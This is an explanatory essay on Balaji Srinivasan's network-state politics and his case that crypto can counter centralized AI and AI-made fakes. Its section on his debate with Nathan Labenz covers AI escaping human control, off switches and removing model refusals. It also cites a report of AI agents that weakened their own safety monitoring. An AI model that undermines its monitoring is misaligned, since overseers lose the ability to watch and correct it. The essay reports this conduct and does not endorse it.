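# Balaji Srinivasan on crypto as a counterweight to centralized AI and state power

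## The Network State and its view of American and Chinese power

Balaji Srinivasan is an American-born Singaporean investor and entrepreneur. He argues that cryptocurrencies, and the record-keeping systems they run on, can counter the concentration of power by large states and artificial intelligence and help people tell real information from fake. He co-founded the genetic-testing company Counsyl in 2007, became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2013, and was the first chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase from 2018 to 2019. In a 2013 talk, "Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit", he urged the technology industry to opt out of American institutions. His 2022 book *The Network State* explains how an online community might become a country.

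The term "exit" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted leaving a failing institution with "voice", or trying to change it from within. Srinivasan firmly favors exit. *The Network State*, a 2021 essay published on the website 1729 before the book, describes his imagined country as "a polity that prizes exit above voice".

A cryptocurrency is digital money that works without a central bank or company in charge of it; Bitcoin is the oldest and largest. Transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger copied across many computers so that no single party can easily alter past entries. Anything recorded there is "on-chain". To spend coins, the holder needs a private key, a secret number that authorizes the payment. Much of Srinivasan's politics depends on who holds that key. When people leave their coins with an exchange such as Coinbase, the company holds the key,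 and a court can order it to hand over the coins. Coins are much harder to seize when their owners keep the key themselves. Srinivasan uses "crypto" for the currencies and the systems around them, and "web3" for online services that run on blockchains.

### From online community to recognized state

In *The Network State*, Srinivasan defines a network state as a "highly aligned online community" that can act collectively, crowdfunds territory around the world and eventually wins diplomatic recognition from existing states. He starts with the world's people and lets each join one or more networks, whereas the nation-state system starts with a map and assigns each patch of land to a government. His longer definition adds features that exclude similar cases such as Facebook and Bitcoin. A network state has a founder whom its members acknowledge, a moral idea that sets it apart, and its own cryptocurrency.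 It governs by consent, within limits set by a "social smart contract" (a smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain). Its land is an "archipelago" of properties that members have bought together. It publishes an on-chain census of its population, income and real estate so that outsiders can audit its claim to be a country.

In *The Network State*, Srinivasan lays out seven steps from an online community to a sovereign state. A founder starts the community, which Srinivasan calls a startup society, and organizes it into a "network union" whose members do things for one another. The members then meet in person, for longer and longer periods, while building an internal economy in cryptocurrency. Once they have trust and savings, they buy apartments, houses and eventually towns. They link these places digitally and use a crypto-based passport to enter them. They then conduct a census.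 Finally, they negotiate recognition from at least one government and gradually gain sovereignty.

The last step, recognition, requires a state's consent, while the earlier ones require only members and money. Srinivasan argues that a community with millions of members and billions in income should be able to get it, "just as Bitcoin has now become a bona fide national currency", a reference to El Salvador, which made bitcoin legal tender in 2021. That precedent weakened in January 2025, when El Salvador's legislature, as part of a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund, dropped the requirement that businesses accept bitcoin. Srinivasan is more guarded in The Network State's *Footnotes*, where he describes recognition as a negotiation whose result a state may later revoke, and expects many startup societies to reach their goals without it.

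### The paper, the party and the protocol

His reasons for leaving depend on his view of who holds power now. In *NYT, CCP, BTC*, part of The Network State, he divides the world among three poles and names each after the source its followers consult for the truth: *The New York Times*, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin (BTC).

| | NYT | CCP | BTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands for | The American establishment | The Communist Party of China | The global internet |
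| Source of truth | The paper | The party | The protocol |
| Economy | The dollar | The digital yuan, China's state digital currency | Web3 and cryptocurrency |
| Ideology, in his terms | "Woke Capital" | "Communist Capital" | "Crypto Capital" |
| Main kind of power | Moral | Martial | Money |

In the "Moral Power, Martial Power, Money Power" section of *The Network State*, Srinivasan describes journalists, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin's holders as networks "upstream of states". He argues that journalists set the moral terms on which American officials act, and that no election removes them. The party has some 95 million members, most of them without senior government posts, and admits them only after essays, references, an exam and at least a year's probation. Bitcoin's holders are outside every state, he says, because states find the coins very hard to seize. Elsewhere in the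 book, he extends this point to strong encryption in general, which makes possible messages that governments cannot read and transactions they cannot intercept, and he concludes that "the Network is the next Leviathan".

These are networks in different senses, though. The Chinese Communist Party appoints officials and commands an army. The *Times* can embarrass an administration but cannot dismiss anyone in it, and Bitcoin's holders share an asset and some software rules but take orders from no one. Srinivasan's claim about the newspaper is the weakest of the three. He supports it mostly with anecdote and analogy, including a comparison of American journalists to the Stasi, the East German secret police.

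He finds a precedent in the mid-twentieth century, when the Soviet Union was the moral power, Nazi Germany the martial power and the United States the money power. The United States outlasted both. He also takes from that period the idea that alliances can shift, and describes three possible ones in The Network State's *Conflicts and Alliances*. The American establishment and crypto can combine against Beijing, since both want to get information and savings past its controls. China and crypto can combine against the dollar. The two governments can also combine against crypto, which he calls the State against the Network. He expects countries and dissidents who want to be under neither Washington nor Beijing to drift towards the crypto pole because they have nowhere else to go.

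Srinivasan acknowledges that his model might become outdated. In "The Dated and the Timeless," a section of *The Network State*, he writes that the American establishment might trade "wokeness" for loyalty to the state, that Xi Jinping might fall from power, or that a mathematical breakthrough or a quantum computer might break Bitcoin. He defends the model anyway, arguing that a wrong model is useful if its failures show where it was wrong.

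### Anarchy, control and the people in between

Srinivasan builds a forecast on this triangle in The Network State's *American Anarchy, Chinese Control, International Intermediate*. He expects the United States to suffer disorder rather than dictatorship, because neither party can govern effectively even when it controls Washington. The causes he lists include polarization, inflation, a government that can no longer build things, defeat abroad, and states that set their own policies on guns, abortion and immigration. He expects the country to split into two camps. "Dollar Green" includes the federal government, the established media, most Democrats, and conservatives, such as some soldiers and police, whose first loyalty is to institutions. "Bitcoin Orange" includes state governments, independent media, most Republicans, and people of every background whose savings have lost value to inflation.

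Srinivasan thinks the conflict would most likely begin after inflation becomes ruinous and the dollar price of bitcoin soars, when an insolvent federal government tries to seize its citizens' coins, as Franklin Roosevelt seized their gold in 1933. Roosevelt's government was gaining strength, but a failing one could empty the exchanges and still have to go house to house for everyone who kept a private key at home. As Srinivasan puts it, "rubber hoses don't scale". Some states would refuse to enforce the seizure. Neither side could back down, because the government would be bankrupt without the coins and the holders would be penniless. The two sides live among each other, so the conflict would have no front lines. Greens would use arrests and deplatforming where they govern, and Oranges would wage an insurgency like Northern Ireland's where they resist. Srinivasan, who says he sides with neither,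 thinks the Oranges might eventually hold some territory and the establishment would probably keep the Northeast and the West Coast.

China, by contrast, tightens control in Srinivasan's scenario. After a failed coup, which Beijing rightly or wrongly blames on the United States, the party uses AI to surveil the whole population. It links the existing system of internal residence permits to WeChat, through which it can cut people off from most services, and to a digital yuan, through which it can freeze their money. Beijing then sells the system to any foreign ruler who fears a coup or American-style chaos. Srinivasan's "specific prediction" is that Chinese people will find it harder and harder to leave the country or take their property out. As evidence, he cites the 8.5 million people who left China in 2021, down from 154 million in 2019.

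He calls everyone who wants neither outcome the International Intermediate, and he puts India and Israel at the front because their emigrants have founded so many technology companies. Most of this group, some 80 percent of humanity, has no common organization. He hopes that part of it, which he calls the Recentralized Center, will organize around web3.

Srinivasan's idea of "recentralization" separates him from the libertarians with whom critics often group him. He rejects Bitcoin maximalism, the view that Bitcoin is the only legitimate digital asset and everything else is a scam, writing that he no more believes in one coin than in one state or one god. He also rejects leaderless decentralization. In The Network State's *Towards a Recentralized Center*, he borrows an example from the historian Yuval Harari. Protestants left the Catholic Church so that everyone could read the Bible for themselves,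 but they soon had a hundred interpretations and founded new churches to settle the disagreements. Srinivasan concludes that people who leave an institution will need another, and that the new one is an improvement because they chose it and are free to leave again. He thinks ultra-libertarian communities tend to fail because their founders underestimate how much cooperation and sacrifice a new society demands. This is a good argument against maximalism, but it does less to show that the new institutions will be better than the old, since a member who has sold a house to join one may find it harder to leave than the institution they left before.

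Srinivasan is less hostile to China than the name "Chinese Control" suggests. He credits the country with having "executed phenomenally well since 1978" and expects many people to prefer its stability to scenes of American gunfire. He argues that the American establishment is less competent than the Chinese Communist Party and no more ethical on civil liberties, citing warrantless surveillance, the confiscation of property without a conviction, and the number of people American wars have killed or displaced.

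He calls the whole thing a "sci-fi scenario" and claims about as much confidence in it as he had in his 2013 talk. He thinks the talk held up fairly well, although the trends it identified provoked countertrends that nobody could yet see. In The Network State's *Victory Conditions and Surprise Endings* he sketches other outcomes. The postwar order may continue. China may link AI to the digital yuan, see every transaction in its economy and make central planning work, a possibility he takes seriously because Uber set prices centrally and beat a rival whose drivers set their own. In the "Duopoly of Digital Despotism", the American establishment and the Chinese Communist Party suppress Bitcoin and web3 together, either openly through the United Nations or tacitly, with the Americans copying Chinese restrictions and perhaps not admitting it. In the last outcome, the most awkward for his own position,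 an AI-equipped China might escape Bitcoin's restraint on war altogether. On his theory, Bitcoin restrains war because a state that cannot seize money cannot pay soldiers, but robots need no pay.

### The forecasts against events

Srinivasan bet that the American collapse he predicted would come quickly. In March 2023, a week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, a pseudonymous Twitter user called James Medlock offered to bet $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. According to Noahpinion's *In which Balaji gives away at least a million dollars*, Srinivasan proposed that Medlock stake one bitcoin, then worth less than $30,000, against his own $1 million. Srinivasan would win if a bitcoin was worth at least $1 million in 90 days. On May 2, about halfway through, he said he had closed the bet, which he looked likely to lose, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Coinbase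 Official Closes Out $1 Million Bitcoin Bet Early* (2023). He paid $500,000 each to Medlock, the charity GiveDirectly and a group of Bitcoin developers, a total of $1.5 million when he owed $1 million. At the end of the 90 days, bitcoin was worth about 3 percent less than on the day of the bet.

In *The Fiat Crisis* (2023), Srinivasan said he had spent the money to send "a provably costly signal" that a crisis of government-issued money was coming. A critic in Flux called this a reframing of a plain loss. The bet's terms give some support to Srinivasan's explanation, because it made no sense as a trade. Anyone who expected bitcoin to reach $1 million could have bought one for under $30,000 and had the same gain with a small fraction of the risk. But Srinivasan also owned a good deal of bitcoin, so he stood to gain if his warning led people to move their money from dollars into bitcoin.

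The probabilities he published with the settlement are a better test than the bet. He gave the United States a 10 percent chance of defaulting within months, 70 percent within years, 19 percent within decades and 1 percent of lasting for centuries. He counted paying debts with newly printed money as default, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Other predictions in the post are easier to check. He expected a contraction possibly worse than 2008, then a flood of new money, then an attempt at "digital lockdown" through a state digital currency. No such contraction came, and annual inflation, which had peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022, just before the book appeared, was down to 3 percent a year later. In late 2026 the American economy is growing and the Treasury is paying its creditors.

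American policy on Bitcoin has gone nearly the opposite way from Srinivasan's scenario. An executive order of January 2025 barred federal agencies from creating a digital dollar and committed the government to protecting people's right to hold their own coins. Another, in March 2025, set up a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve and barred the Treasury from selling the bitcoin in it. Bitcoin's price did soar, as in his trigger sequence, passing $120,000 that year, but there was no ruinous inflation beforehand and no general seizure afterward. A future administration could reverse these policies. Still, the scenario assumed that the federal government would be hostile to Bitcoin, and it became a large holder instead. It acquired its coins by confiscating them in criminal and civil cases. In October 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had custody of about 127,000 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion,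 from a single fraud investigation. This shows that a determined state can get hold of very large sums when it has a specific target, though that is very different from searching a whole population house to house.

The prediction about China extrapolated from a short and unusual period. China lifted its pandemic border controls in January 2023 and resumed issuing ordinary passports, and foreign travel recovered. Many officials and state employees still have to hand in their passports, and strict limits on moving money abroad predate the digital yuan. Srinivasan's later remarks fit the general prediction poorly. By 2025 he was describing wealthy Chinese who had moved to Singapore and Dubai, and saying that Xi Jinping was content to see older entrepreneurs leave because a younger, more nationalist generation would replace them.

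### China against the internet

Those remarks come from The a16z Show's *Balaji and Dan Wang* (2026), a conversation recorded in 2025 with Wang, whose book *Breakneck* contrasts China's "engineering state" with America's "lawyerly" one. Srinivasan has kept the triangle he described in 2022 but no longer counts the *Times* as one of its corners. He told Wang that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, broke the paper's hold and that the paper will not get it back. He also now divides America into Blue, Red and Tech. He thinks the dollar is the last thing holding Blue and Red together, and he expects the country to end as the Soviet Union did. Tech America, in his view, is really the internet, and will outlive the country as Christianity outlived Rome. He was more cheerful on The a16z Show in January 2026, when he told the investor Ben Horowitz that "the Internet is to America as America was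 to Britain."

Because Srinivasan thinks the United States is "going to zero", he sees China and the internet as the remaining powers, and Bitcoin rather than America as "the genuine balance" to the Chinese Communist Party. He now expects China to become the most powerful physical force in history, five or ten times as strong as America at its peak. The Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, now seems farsighted to him because it may also stop enemies from controlling drones or spreading divisive messages inside the country. He compares Xi to Roosevelt, who abused his powers and made serious mistakes but whose country "screwed up the least". He suggests that even the crackdown on property, gaming and tutoring firms may have been sound, because advanced manufacturing took their place. But he sees a danger in a China without a rival. He thinks news that other countries had given up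 on lockdowns helped end China's own, and a state with no one left to check it abroad would get fewer such signals.

Some of Srinivasan's evidence for American collapse is loose. He told Wang that the national debt is really $175 trillion, not $36 trillion, but the larger figure includes decades of promised pension and medical benefits on top of what the government has borrowed.

Wang accepted much of the case for Chinese industry but disputed the conclusion. China has falling property values, high youth unemployment, deflation and a leader who purges his own generals and ministers. It also harmed itself with the one-child policy and the Shanghai lockdown. Wang argued that each country grows overconfident when it is ahead, blunders, and then works harder when it is behind, so he expects a long, close race in which neither collapses. His view seems to fit the record so far better than Srinivasan's.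 Srinivasan's forecasts since 2022 have been strongest on Chinese manufacturing, where he extended a trend already under way, and weakest where they depended on the United States breaking down within a few years.

Wang also asked what would happen if Washington and Beijing, which both have reason to dislike Bitcoin, crushed it. "Oh, that's the question," Srinivasan replied, then talked about the decline of the *Times*. Later in the conversation he said that nobody could meet China's drones with force, and that the answer had to be nonviolence, decentralization and invisibility. He did not explain how those would protect a currency from two governments acting together, an outcome he had called the Duopoly of Digital Despotism three years earlier.

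## Whether crypto can offset concentrated AI

Robots need no pay, as Srinivasan concedes, so money that governments cannot seize will not restrain a government with enough robots. His case for crypto as a check on AI has to rest on other arguments, and others made the most familiar one before he did. At Stanford on January 31, 2018, the investor Peter Thiel said that "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist", as Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) reported. CTOvision also quotes the plainer sentence before it: "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing." In a 2019 talk, published as Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), Thiel repeated the line and suggested that the contrarian bet was on a swing back towards decentralization and privacy.

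Chris Dixon runs Andreessen Horowitz's crypto investing. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, he said that AI, "left unchecked on its current trajectory", would probably bring further consolidation because it rewards companies with large amounts of data and capital. He works on blockchains because he sees them as "a potential counterbalancing force".

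Srinivasan accepts only half of this argument. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, he writes that AI is "empirically decentralizing rather than centralizing" because there are so many AI companies, small teams can do more with the tools, and good open models keep coming. He does think crypto can constrain AI, but in a narrower sense than Dixon does. AI can break a captcha, the puzzle websites use to screen out bots, but it cannot fake a balance on a blockchain. That protection is useful, but it does not by itself offset the power of the companies that own the AI.

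### From Beijing's AI to everyone's

In *The Network State*, Srinivasan argues that AI mostly strengthens the Chinese Communist Party, one of the three poles of his triangle, because the party relies on loyalty, and propaganda cannot turn a robot against its orders. In "Bitcoin Ends Human War, but not Robot War", he sees one obstacle to robot armies, that somebody still has to pay for the factories. If China got past this "bootstrap problem", he writes, its AI might beat both of the other poles.

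By December 2023, Srinivasan expected many AIs, each run by its own community. He made this case to the podcast host Nathan Labenz in Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, arguing that people who fear a single AI will turn everyone into paper clips have unknowingly borrowed the vengeful god of the Bible. He proposed a "polytheistic" picture instead, in which Americans, Chinese, Indians and others each have an AI god and the gods fight each other. A community would crowdfund its own system, which might speak as Jesus or as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, and engineers would tend it as priests tend a temple.

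He had not changed his mind about China, whose AI he called "ultra centralized". The two positions are consistent if the many AI gods are rivals and each is supreme within its own society. Srinivasan imagines an eventual "AI brain" at the center of a civilization, "coordinating all the people around it". Rival systems would check such a brain from outside, but the civilization's members might have no more say over it than Chinese citizens have over Beijing's AI. Their protection would depend on whether they could leave.

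### The argument with Labenz

Srinivasan's fiercest remarks in the interview were about regulation. Six weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Srinivasan saw it as the start of a "software FDA", a reference to the agency that approves American drugs. "They don't care about AI safety," he said of the government. "What they care about is AI control." As evidence, he pointed to the government's record elsewhere, citing the allegation that American money had paid for the research that produced COVID-19. He also compared AI to nuclear technology, where he said regulation had left the country with bombs but little cheap power. He warned that San Francisco could become the Xerox PARC of AI, after the laboratory that invented much of personal computing but let others profit from it.

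The order was milder than Srinivasan made it sound, since it required developers to report on such models but did not set any caps. He replied that the first income tax form had been simple too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of late 2026, the companies with the strongest models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are still based in or near San Francisco.

Srinivasan wanted to distribute AI models widely instead of regulating them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and he argued that nobody has an advantage if everybody has one. He thought the decentralized camp would also gain by ignoring copyright and training on every film, song and book, perhaps on servers in India, which had built a drug industry by disregarding Western patents. On safety, he conjectured that anyone with a model's weights can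 search for inputs that make it fail, almost like "magical words" that power it down. Labenz supported this with the example of researchers at FAR AI, who had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that any good human player would have defeated easily. But access to the weights also helps attackers, who can train away a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall a downloaded copy.

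This argument rested on Srinivasan's claim that AI cannot become independent of people. To survive without them, he argued, a program would need robots to dig ore, build data centers and fight off humans, and those robots do not exist. Microsoft, Apple and Google can also kill a rogue program by pushing an update to a billion devices. Srinivasan doubted that an AI could persuade people to do its work instead, because employees have their own interests and defect when orders go too far against them. Drones would do whatever their owners wanted, but he expected private keys to divide control of them among many owners before there were enough drones to matter.

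This is an odd argument for a decentralist, because it relies on an off switch controlled by a few executives at three American companies. They cannot use it to shut down an open-weight model running on a server they do not control.

Labenz agreed with much of the politics but doubted that AI would remain a tool. In chess, human-machine teams once beat the best machines, and now the human adds nothing. In a Google DeepMind study of difficult diagnoses, the AI alone did better than doctors working with it. He thought turning a language model into an agent took little more than giving it a goal and running it in a loop. Srinivasan kept asking what the "actuator" would be, meaning the person or machine that would physically do the killing. Labenz replied that humans have driven species to extinction mostly by changing their habitat, not by hunting them down, and that an economy AIs ran among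 themselves could do the same to people.

Srinivasan granted that AI would probably make many people economically marginal. He compared this to the collapse of farm employment and said it still belonged to the "normal world". But the concession weakens his point that AI depends on humans for upkeep. If most people no longer matter to production, AI depends only on the engineers he calls its priests and on whoever pays them.

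The premise that has held up worst is that a human must always type the prompts. Srinivasan still held it in July 2025, when he discussed his post in *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025), an episode of The a16z Show. The post describes agents that cannot set complex goals or properly verify their own output. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An off switch also helps less if nobody sees a reason to use it. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), ABC News reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

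Srinivasan's premise about AI's physical limits has held up better, since no AI mines its own ore or runs its own power stations. He was also right that no single model would pull far ahead, though a handful of companies own the leading models.

### Four kinds of counterweight

Money that is hard to freeze is the oldest of the mechanisms. *The Network State* argues that rubber hoses, used to beat passwords out of people, "don't scale." Before it can search house to house, a government must connect each wallet to a name and each name to an address, and establish jurisdiction. Some owners will also have split their keys among several people or locked their coins until a set date. Such money therefore limits confiscation and financial blacklisting. For example, a dissident group could keep paying for servers after its bank closed its account.

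Crypto does not limit a company that trains models with its own money, and AI makes it easier for states to force people to hand over their keys. Srinivasan allows for one exception to his argument, a cheap army of AI police drones, "something China may ultimately be capable of". AI will probably make the earlier steps of coercion easier before it can supply the physical force. Connecting wallets to names, for example, is largely a matter of finding patterns in public records, which software can do long before robots can carry out raids.

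The second mechanism is scarcity. The organizers' summary of Srinivasan's *Decentralized AI* (2024), a talk at the SuperAI conference, contrasts AI, which is abundant and probabilistic, with crypto, which is scarce and deterministic. He had earlier told Labenz that an AI "can't mint more Bitcoin". Bitcoin's rules allow 21 million coins, and generating more text or video doesn't add to that number. This limits counterfeiting. Srinivasan's post describes the barrier as "provably" beyond AI, which goes too far, because nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind Bitcoin's signatures are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. Scarcity also doesn't redistribute wealth, and a company that grows rich on AI can buy large numbers of coins.

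Crypto could also serve as money for AI agents. Srinivasan told Labenz that blockchains offer property rights and contract law across borders, "enforced by an impartial authority", and that such rules could bind AIs too. Two agents whose owners share no bank, court or government could then trade with each other. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, that autonomous software already carries out financial transactions with no human involved.

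These payments weaken banks and card companies as gatekeepers, since a program can hold a private key even if no bank will give it an account. But many of the systems use stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and backs with dollars, so the issuer becomes a gatekeeper instead. Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 to let software pay for online services, and designed it largely for stablecoins. Issuers can freeze these tokens, and a July 2025 US law requires them to be able to do so when they receive a lawful order. Tether, the largest issuer, says it had frozen more than $3 billion of its tokens by early 2026.

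Only the fourth mechanism, crowdfunded computing, directly addresses the concentration of AI. According to the organizers, Srinivasan's 2024 talk raised the possibility of using crypto to fund and run model training. He had earlier told Labenz that the money might come from crypto billionaires. He calculated that they would make up between a third and a half of the world's billionaires if bitcoin reached a few hundred thousand dollars. They would be "the unlocked pool of capital" and would submit to neither Washington nor Beijing.

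The method works on a small scale. Volunteers train copies of a model on their own machines and exchange updates over the internet, while a blockchain keeps track of the contributions and pays for them in tokens. In March 2026 a group called Covenant announced a model with 72 billion parameters, trained in this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text (here a token is a fragment of a word, not a coin). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

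6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

That is about one two-hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order, which the largest commercial runs had already passed in 2025. The gap may narrow, because the research institute Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier runs. The funding gap is also wide. The largest initial coin offering, a sale of new tokens to the public, raised about $4 billion for the EOS blockchain in 2017 and 2018. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI.

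### Chips, electricity and capital

Those sums are the core of the case against Srinivasan. Control over AI comes from chips, electricity, data centers and the capital to buy them, and recording their ownership on a ledger doesn't change who owns them. According to Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, "a handful of companies control the compute, data, and frontier models." Decentralized projects buy the same chips from the same few suppliers. Physical coercion also scales much better against data centers than against people. A person can memorize a private key, but a large data center needs a power line, a cooling system and a permit, so any government can find it.

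Crypto is losing some of its own infrastructure to AI. Wu notes that Bitcoin mines, the warehouses of computers that process the currency's transactions, are becoming AI data centers. Their owners already have the large electricity supply that AI companies need most, and they can earn more from it by supplying those companies than by mining Bitcoin.

Power in crypto is also concentrated. The media scholar Nathan Schneider, a critic of *The Network State*, points out that wealthy "whales" have dominated the sale of new tokens and that Srinivasan's former employer, Andreessen Horowitz, has become dominant in many leading blockchain projects. In *Notes on old religion for new network sovereigns*, Schneider argues that Srinivasan's framework would result in a kind of monarchy modeled on the technology chief executive. Bitcoin miners combine their computing power in pools to even out their income,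 and in 2025 the two largest pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together produced about half of all new blocks. A pool has less power than its share of blocks, because its members can switch to another pool within minutes. Owners of voting tokens can't lose power this way. The crypto billionaires whom Srinivasan counts on to fund free AI would also be a small elite.

Andreessen Horowitz has the most money behind the opposite view. a16z crypto's *AI x crypto crossovers* argues that blockchains allow services that are "credibly neutral, and ownable by users", and that they offer a counterbalance by changing who gets paid. Dixon made a similar case for decentralizing AI's infrastructure in George and Dixon's *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon* (2025). The firm dropped "crypto" from its fund's name in 2026, but that is little evidence for or against the argument.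 The argument's weak point is that shared ownership of a service does not give the owners a frontier model to run on it.

### A model on every laptop

Srinivasan's best answer to that problem relies more on open-weight models than on tokens. In *Personal, Private, Programmable*, a talk at the SuperAI conference in June, Srinivasan (2026) described a laptop that holds its owner's private keys, files in open formats and an AI model that works offline. Members of a community would exchange encrypted files through their own server or a public blockchain and would no longer need Google's cloud. He said that hundreds of millions of people already have crypto wallets, which solves an old problem in cryptography. People used to lose their keys or leave them exposed, but now they have a financial reason to keep them safe and accessible.

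He expects AI to drive people off the cloud, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software, will make almost anything on a public server vulnerable. Blockchains will go through "a whole wave of crypto hacks" first, because stealing from them is so profitable, but he thinks the survivors will be the safest systems available, hardened by a "public billion-dollar bug bounty". That may be true of the surviving chains, but people with savings on the others would still lose money.

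The talk is stronger on the models themselves. Srinivasan said open-weight models were only "a few months behind" the best closed ones, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months. A lag that short limits the leading companies' power, because a community that is cut off or faces higher prices can switch to a model that is nearly as good and that nobody can take away. This protection comes mostly from open weights, though, and crypto adds little more than the keys and usernames. Open weights also don't remove the advantage of scale. A laptop can run one copy of a modest model, while a company with a data center can run thousands of copies of a better one.

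Srinivasan also predicted that closed labs would struggle to earn back what they spend, because open models "distill" them, or learn from their output. If he is right about both the distillation and the losses, open models depend on spending that their own success will cut off. They also depend on whoever chooses to release them. His first example was "the Chinese open models", with European ones as a second source, so a laptop meant to make its owner independent of Washington and Beijing would probably run software from a company that answers to Beijing. If those releases stopped, copies already downloaded would keep working, but new models would have to come from somewhere else, and the crowdfunded training runs that might produce them are still hundreds of times too small.

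## Whether cryptography can show what is real

Srinivasan hopes that cryptography will restore trust in information. One of its tools is the digital signature, a code showing that the holder of a particular private key approved a particular piece of data. A phone can check a signature in a fraction of a second, so his hope does not depend on who owns the data centers. His 2022 book treated a government that rewrites the past as the chief danger and AI fakes as one worry among several, but AI fakes have since become the focus of his argument.

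### From cryptohistory to "crypto makes it real again"

The Network State's *Microhistory and Macrohistory* describes "cryptohistory", a signed and dated log of everything people choose to make public, from donations to birth certificates. Srinivasan calls this the "ledger of record" and wants to keep it on public blockchains. A few companies now hold most of the digital record and can delete parts of it under pressure. His example is the photograph of Stalin with his associates. If somebody had recorded the original on a blockchain before censors airbrushed it, anyone could later show that it came first.

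CoinDesk's *History That We Can Trust* (2022) also presents blockchains as the first record of events that nobody can rewrite. Its author recalls browsing messages stored in Bitcoin's blockchain and finding trading tips and cars for sale alongside statements about oil pipeline protests. Bitcoin preserves such messages whether or not they are true. Srinivasan acknowledged this limit in the book, writing that a later observer could confirm that a certain key had recorded a certain photo at a certain time, but might still suspect that the photo was fake.

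His slogan has since become bolder. He called a 2023 talk "AI Makes Everything Easy to Fake – Crypto Makes it Hard Again", according to Chainlink Today's *Balaji Srinivasan Explains How Crypto Can Combat AI-Generated Misinformation*. He used nearly the same words in a December 2024 post, which Benzinga reproduces, to predict that crypto would catch up with AI in prestige. U.Today's *Crypto vs AI* reported that by November 2025 the line had become "AI makes everything fake, and crypto makes it real again". The older wording is about difficulty, and cryptography does make some kinds of forgery very difficult, but the newer wording credits crypto with something the book had said a blockchain could not do.

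### Cheap to make, expensive to check

a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026) presents Srinivasan's economic argument that AI makes things easier to create and harder to check. In Network School's *The Only Defense Against AI with Uma Roy* (2026), a podcast conversation with the co-founder of the cryptography company Succinct, he said that AI raises productivity among people who trust each other and share information, but produces spam and scams between strangers. Someone who sends out an unedited AI slide deck, for example, saves their own time by using up the reader's. He therefore expects AI to create "massive numbers of jobs in proctoring and verification".

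This fits hiring and journalism, where a reader cannot easily tell whether an applicant or a source exists. It fits mathematics and programming less well, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests with very little effort. Checking takes the most work when somebody has to find out what happened in the physical world, and cryptography helps least there.

One of his remedies is to charge for access. In the 2023 talk he proposed that websites ask visitors to pay a little or to put down a deposit in cryptocurrency. A spammer gains from sending a message when

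p × v > c,

where p is the chance that the message works, v is the gain if it does, and c is the cost of sending it. A scam that earns $1,000 once in 100,000 attempts is worth one cent per message, so a ten-cent charge stops it. A forged video with a 1 percent chance of earning $1 million is worth $10,000, and the charge makes no difference. Fees deter bulk fakes much better than the carefully targeted ones that do the most harm.

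His other remedy is for people to publish evidence along with their claims, in a form that others can check. "Going direct" is Silicon Valley's term for founders addressing the public themselves instead of through reporters. *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media* (Srinivasan and Torenberg, 2025) presented this practice as no longer optional, but an audience that has stopped trusting reporters then has only the founder's word. In an April 2026 episode of The a16z Show, Srinivasan amended the advice to "prove correct, not just go direct." He had proposed the same for science in a 2022 interview on The Knowledge Project, where he described a "chain of custody for data" running from the instrument to the paper and through every later citation.

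Srinivasan's favorite example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022 and lost more than $400 million in coins to a thief within hours. If you ask an AI system to summarize the episode, he says, its sources will include on-chain records of the coins leaving. Those records show the amounts, times and addresses, and no newspaper or government can revise them.

The blockchain records do not show who took the coins, and they reveal little about the larger crime at FTX. The company had lent billions of dollars of its customers' deposits to its founder's trading firm, and it tracked those deposits in a private database. Prosecutors proved the fraud with computer code, internal documents and testimony from former executives. Outsiders might have caught it sooner if FTX had published signed statements of what it owed each customer. The case therefore supports Srinivasan's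 advice to other companies more than his claim that the chain is where the truth can be found.

### What a signed video proves

Many people who worry about fakes have given up on spotting them. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024), from a research center at Stanford, observes that AI images will keep improving while human eyesight will not, and recommends authenticating genuine pictures instead. Roy told Srinivasan that when Succinct tested the leading commercial detectors on AI-altered pictures, they gave one doctored receipt a 36 percent chance of being AI-made, and a slight blur cut the score for such images to about 4 percent. Srinivasan asked how genuine photographs had scored, but Roy could not say, and without that figure the 36 percent means little. Succinct also has a stake in the result because it is building the alternative. Still, a detector that fails when an image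 is slightly blurred will not stop anyone trying to deceive.

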